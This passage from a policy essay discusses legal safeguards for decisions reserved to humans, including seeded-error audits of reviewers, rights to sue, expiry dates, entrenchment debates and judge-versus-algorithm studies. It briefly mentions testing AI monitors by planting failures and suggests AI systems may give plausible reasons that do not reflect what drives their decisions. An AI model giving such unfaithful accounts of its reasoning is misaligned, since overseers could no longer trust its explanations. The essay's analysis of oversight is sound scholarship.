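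Pistillo and colleagues propose two tests for AI companies. The first would measure how many flaws planted across all the work of a company's AI agents get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The second would measure how often the people who approve major decisions reject deliberately flawed proposals. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the work after those monitors do.

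For the welfare agency, suppose an auditor plants 50 errors a year. The officers catch 40 in the first year (80 percent) and 25 in the next (50 percent). Some of the drop could be luck, because 50 cases is a small sample. The standard error measures how much the difference between two such results would typically vary by chance:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 percentage points.

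The 30-point fall is therefore about 3.3 standard errors. If the officers were as attentive as before and the planted errors equally difficult, a gap this large would appear well under 1 percent of the time. The auditor has good evidence that review has got worse, even though the law's text and the signatures on the files are unchanged.

But the same test can miss gradual erosion if the auditor compares each year only with the last. Suppose the officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors in the first year, then 37, 34, 31, 28 and 25. Each annual fall is 6 points, less than one standard error, so the auditor could honestly report every year that nothing significant had changed. Comparing the sixth year with the first shows the same 30-point fall as before. The law should therefore fix the first year as the baseline, much as a cap on exceptions needs a base year. Planting more errors also makes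 a decline easier to detect. With 500 a year, a fall from 80 to 70 percent would be about 3.7 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for a sample of 50.

The auditor also has to count how many correct drafts the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The errors must be realistic, and an agency that writes its own has a reason to make them easy to catch. The method works best where there is a known right answer. An auditor can plant a wrong income figure, but experts may disagree about whether an applicant made reasonable efforts to find work.

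A score changes little unless it has consequences. A statute could suspend use of the software's drafts if detection fell below a set level, until the agency hired more officers or gave its existing ones more time. None of the rules in force on reserved decisions includes such a provision.

### Giving someone a reason and a right to object

An agency has much more reason to obey a rule if breaking it makes its decisions invalid. France already voids certain automated decisions if the agency doesn't state in them that an algorithm produced them. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive unlawful decisions can become. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one woman's debt had no lawful basis, and the next year it announced that it would refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

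That remedy came years after the scheme began, and courts may hesitate to undo thousands of decisions at once. German administrative law, for example, generally does not let people overturn a decision because of a procedural fault that clearly made no difference to the result. An agency could use that rule to defend a correct refusal that no officer had read. A statute on reserved decisions would have to exclude this defence. It should also void only unfavourable decisions, so that people don't lose benefits because of the agency's mistake.

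Invalidity helps only if somebody has **standing** to bring the case, and SB 947 does not give workers standing. Letting individuals sue still isn't enough against gradual erosion, because each applicant sees only their own file. An association could collect thousands of files and show the pattern. In *Repubblika*, an association was able to bring the case because Maltese law let it challenge legislation without showing that it had suffered any harm itself.

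Legislators can weaken a right to sue when it exposes companies to very large damages. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The legislature limited each person to a single award the following year.

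**Independent auditors** can look for patterns without waiting for a complaint, but they need access and a clear rule on who must hire them. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. When Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. At AI companies, access is a problem. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, readers could not see most of the decisive evidence because it was redacted, and a planned check of computing power used for safety was dropped midway.

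### Exceptions that end and definitions that stay put

An **expiry date** ends an exception unless someone assembles a majority to renew it. Without one, the exception lasts until a majority repeals it.

Legislatures often renew temporary powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress expanded the FBI's power to obtain business records and set the expansion to expire at the end of 2005. It extended the deadline several times before letting the expanded power lapse in 2020. The deadline had an effect once, in 2015, when it forced a vote and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under this power, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. Germany's parliament also passed temporary counter-terrorism powers after 2001, extended them repeatedly and made them permanent in 2020.

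Expiry dates therefore work best when legislators have new information by the deadline. A law could ensure this by allowing renewal only after an auditor has published the latest seeded-error results and the total share of cases that software decides. It could also make all the exceptions expire on the same day, so that legislators had to vote on the combined 56 percent of cases rather than on five separate exceptions of 15 percent.

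Guarding against reinterpretation requires a different tool. If a minister can redefine human involvement by regulation, as in Britain, none of the other tools is secure, because the minister can define rubber-stamping as real review. The legislature can put the **definition in the statute** and let the executive add requirements but not remove them. For example, a minister could raise the minimum review time as cases became more complex but would need a new statute to lower it. The drawback is that a fixed definition written for today's software may fit badly in ten years. Courts can also still read it narrowly.

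### Matching the tools to the threats

| Tool | What it works against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total exceptions | Exceptions | The agency can give software the hardest cases and still meet the cap |
| Non-regression rule | Repeal and exceptions | Courts may overlook small cuts, and a higher-ranking law can override it |
| Presumption of influence | Rubber-stamping | Companies may produce paperwork in place of real review |
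| Corroboration from another source | Rubber-stamping | Reviewers tend to look for support and not for contrary evidence |
| Seeded-error tests | Rubber-stamping | Planted errors may be too easy, and some decisions have no known right answer |
| Invalidity | Rubber-stamping and unauthorised automation | Courts may excuse a missing human if the result was correct |
| Standing for associations | Any unlawful step, including a wrong reinterpretation | It cannot stop a step that is lawful |
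| Independent auditors | Rubber-stamping and hidden automation | Companies may restrict access or decide that the duty does not cover them |
| Expiry dates | Exceptions | Legislatures renew out of habit |
| Definitions fixed in statute | Reinterpretation by the executive | The words may become outdated, and courts can still reinterpret them |

The welfare agency would need several of these tools at once. A cap on exceptions would keep enough cases with the officers, but only a seeded-error test would reveal whether the officers were reading the cases. The test would need an auditor whom the agency could not dismiss, and applicants would need a way to challenge decisions made after the officers had failed the test.

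A legislature can weaken these tools gradually too. It might lower the 70 percent floor to 65 because of a staffing emergency, or cut the number of planted errors from 500 to 50 to save money. With 50, the auditor could no longer reliably detect a 10-point fall in the officers' performance.

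## Should reserved human decisions be entrenched at all?

A legislature that expects its successors to weaken these tools could entrench them, along with the decisions they protect. But there are serious reasons not to: later voters may disagree, software may make the decisions better than people do, the legislature may have reserved the wrong decisions, and judges would gain a great deal of power over the result.

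### Binding the next generation

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against permanent laws in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not burden those who come after them. From mortality tables he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that a majority's decision loses its authority after about 19 years, and that every constitution and law should expire then.

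Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can simply repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from doing so. His criticism applies even more strongly to entrenched rules, which are deliberately made hard to repeal.

Madison's reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, was mostly practical. He warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, most property rights would lapse with them, factions would fight over what to renew, and the country might be left without a government. He thought a law needed only tacit acceptance, which people give by not objecting to it. This is a good defence of ordinary laws but a weaker one of a rule that takes a two-thirds vote to change, because 60 percent of legislators can object openly and still fail to change it.

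Madison also argued that the dead leave improvements behind, and that people who enjoy them take on the obligations that come with them. A welfare agency with trained officers could count as such an improvement. Engin and colleagues add that a government can bind later voters by automating, because its successors may find software very hard to remove once it is built into a benefits system. Both forbidding automation and allowing it can therefore limit the next generation's choices.

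In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai accepts that countries should use unamendable rules with great care. He answers Jefferson's objection by arguing that such rules bind only the bodies with delegated power to amend the constitution, while the people remain free to make a new one.

The freedom to replace a constitution is hard to use. A country might do it to change its form of government, but is unlikely to do it just to let software decide benefit claims. Roznai's reply therefore suits a principle such as democracy much better than a list of administrative decisions. But he also holds that a clause added by amendment can't be made fully unamendable, so most countries would only be choosing how large a majority is needed to change it. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* treats the size of that majority as a separate and more reasonable question than whether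 past generations may bind the living at all.

### When the machine decides better

Keeping a decision in human hands can do harm. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human decisions, and it then found defective pipes far less often.

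The stakes are higher in bail hearings. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm's bail decisions, and estimated that it could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk score did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. The researchers also calculated that letting the score or a language model decide alone would have produced worse results, though language models have improved a lot since.

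Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on bail, sentencing and parole and found that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results. They cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who would reoffend or miss court and one who wouldn't, the tools rated the first as riskier about 64 to 73 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Most tools now in use rely on fairly simple statistics, so these figures are weak evidence of what current AI could do.

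AI has done better at applying legal rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. In another experiment, AI models made no mistakes in deciding which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, but human judges made some. Posner still has doubts, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" in a close case.

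Consistency can also hide a disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the disputed answers, one examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that reading. If software marked every paper, the minority reading would disappear without anyone having decided it was wrong.

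*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar when people and AI models graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did, but only weakly with the people's combined view. This is not strong evidence against the models, because the people barely agreed with one another when scoring comprehensiveness.

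### Huq's alternative

Huq rejects all the main arguments for a general right to a human decision. One argument is that an algorithm gives no reasons. Huq answers that its designers built their reasons into it when they chose its data and its goal. Another is that an algorithm judges people by the groups they belong to. He answers that good human judgment also relies on generalisations, and that a machine can take account of evidence about the individual as well.

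He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The tool would need sound training data and would have to meet industry standards, as well as legal requirements on fair procedure, privacy and equality. Reviewers would check how the tool performs overall.

In the online magazine Psyche, Huq warns that individual appeals to a human can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the welfare agency's program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 200 people who appeal, only 10 have a valid claim, and the officers who hear the appeals get 90 percent of them right. They correct 9 wrong refusals but overturn 19 correct ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 60. Appeals can reduce mistakes if more of the people who appeal have valid claims. If 40 of the 200 did, the officers would correct 36 wrong refusals and overturn 16 correct ones, and the number of mistakes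 would fall from 50 to 30. Even in the first case, some voters might accept 19 undeserved payments in order to correct 9 wrongful refusals.

Huq considers machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts do, and to decisions for which there is too little data. But he bases these limits on what the technology can do, and he was writing in 2020, mainly about software that makes predictions. Such limits are poor candidates for entrenchment because they may soon be out of date.

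### Does every decision need someone to answer for it?

Engin and colleagues concede that software may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but argue that these qualities improve the decision without making anyone answerable for it. They also reject the argument that people have made the decision because people wrote the program. Some of the decisions they would reserve for humans are ones that nobody can fully specify in advance, so the programmers cannot have settled them. Having a second AI check the first still leaves no person responsible.

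Bail shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that choosing how high a risk justifies detention is a value judgment. A threshold of 20 percent means jailing many people who would have done nothing wrong, while a threshold of 45 percent lets more future offenders go free. Accuracy alone can't determine the right figure, but a legislature could choose it, answer to voters for it, and let software apply it. Anyone who says a judge must decide each case has to argue that bail involves more than prediction. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue this about decisions on people generally. They say software gives more weight to what can be counted and so changes the nature of the decision.

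The welfare agency makes very different kinds of decisions. Each year it raises payments in line with prices. This involves no coercion or moral judgment, and Engin and colleagues say their principle does not apply to such cases. The agency also stops people's entire income if they haven't tried hard enough to find work. The case for an accountable officer is strong here, because the decision takes judgment and a person who loses their home as a result may never get it back. Refusing a claim because the applicant earns too much falls in between. The calculation is routine, but a mistake can be just as harmful if the appeal takes six months.

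The two sides nearly agree on routine decisions. Engin and colleagues want someone to monitor the overall pattern of decisions continuously, with the power to correct it, which is much like Huq's review of the whole tool. They also accept that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help. The Robodebt scheme supports this approach. An officer applying its faulty formula by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts, so it was more important to have someone accountable for the formula than to have someone sign each letter.

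Requiring an accountable human to decide can do harm even where the case for accountability is strong. Suppose judges needlessly jail 300 people a year before trial, and software would needlessly jail 100. Leaving the decision to judges would then needlessly jail 200 more people a year, who could fairly ask why having a responsible judge matters more than their freedom. A legislature could require the judge and the software to agree before anyone is jailed. A judge would still have to approve every detention, and at most 100 people a year would be jailed needlessly. But a dangerous defendant would go free if either the judge or the software wrongly rated them safe.

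### Locking in the wrong list

Lawmakers may reserve decisions that software ought to make, or overlook decisions that later become important. The rule against trustees delegating investments would have been much harder to correct if it had been in a constitution. Public opinion may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day demand that AI make government decisions. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that reformers have proposed thousands of amendments to the US Constitution in the past half-century without success.

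A legislature can limit the damage by making the lock temporary, which *An Unamendable Constitution* (2018) calls temporal unamendability. For example, the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. A ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it, but by then the lock had protected a terrible practice for almost twenty years.

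When a temporary lock ends, the rule can stay in force as ordinary law until a majority repeals it. This avoids the sudden gap that Madison feared. But opponents can wait for the lock to expire, and that may happen just when the pressure to automate is greatest.

Scheduled review comes closer to what Jefferson wanted. Fourteen American states ask their voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Between the mid-1980s and 2024, none of these votes led to a convention. Voters may have been content, or the question may have become a formality. Either way, each generation was asked, which is better evidence of consent than silence. A review of reserved decisions would be more useful if legislators first saw new comparisons of officers and software, including the mistakes each makes.

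A third possibility is to entrench a short core and leave everything else in ordinary law. If the core contains only decisions that people should make however good the software becomes, entrenching it won't turn out to be a mistake when the software improves. But a simple majority could still automate all the other decisions.

### Judges, and what belongs in the core

Somebody has to interpret the core, and Roznai acknowledges the objection that enforcing unamendable rules makes courts the final arbiters of a society's values. Judges would also have a personal interest in some cases, such as one about whether software may decide bail. They may not be neutral about the technology, since surveys cited by University of Chicago Law School suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way.

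Leaving the interpretation to a minister, as Britain does, is also risky, because a minister who wants to save money has an interest in a loose definition. Drafters can limit judges' power by naming specific decisions, but a specific list becomes outdated sooner than a broad principle. A supermajority rule is a reasonable compromise, because a large enough majority can correct both the list and the judges' interpretations. Under an eternity clause, either correction would require a new constitution.

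The main proposals would put quite different things in the core.

| Proposal | What people would keep | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Engin and colleagues | Decisions involving fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgment | Other decisions, with monitoring of the overall pattern |
| Huq | Decisions with an ethical element or too little data | High-volume predictions, if the tool is well calibrated |
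| Caputo | Possibly the final say on critical AI risk thresholds and on military uses of autonomous AI | Much of the technical work of governing AI, under procedural safeguards |

The first proposal is the best suited to entrenchment because the reasons for it don't depend on the quality of the software. It would also give judges the most to interpret. They would have to decide, for example, whether refusing a benefit is "coercive", which is far from obvious. A legislature could narrow the proposal to a few decisions that clearly qualify, such as imprisoning someone or taking a child from its parents.

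Caputo addresses a different problem, which is that regulators may need AI to keep up with AI. One of his examples is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. An AI could decide where a company should focus its limited testing, perhaps with less bias than people about where the dangers are. It would have to explain its choices, and people would have to approve any very large change. He also suggests that if access to computing power becomes essential to ordinary life, people may need procedural rights when an AI allocates it, as they have with welfare benefits. He proposes that AIs making governance decisions should consider and respond to public comments.

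These safeguards depend heavily on whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's reasoning could eventually provide a better check than anyone has on human officials. Posner told his audience that AI produces plausible legal arguments that may not be what drives its decisions, according to University of Chicago Law School. If Posner is right, requiring reasons could give regulators false confidence. But a constitutional ban on using AI to govern AI would deprive them of useful help if Caputo's hope comes true. Further research may settle the question, so for now the rules on this use of AI belong in ordinary law, where a legislature can change them.
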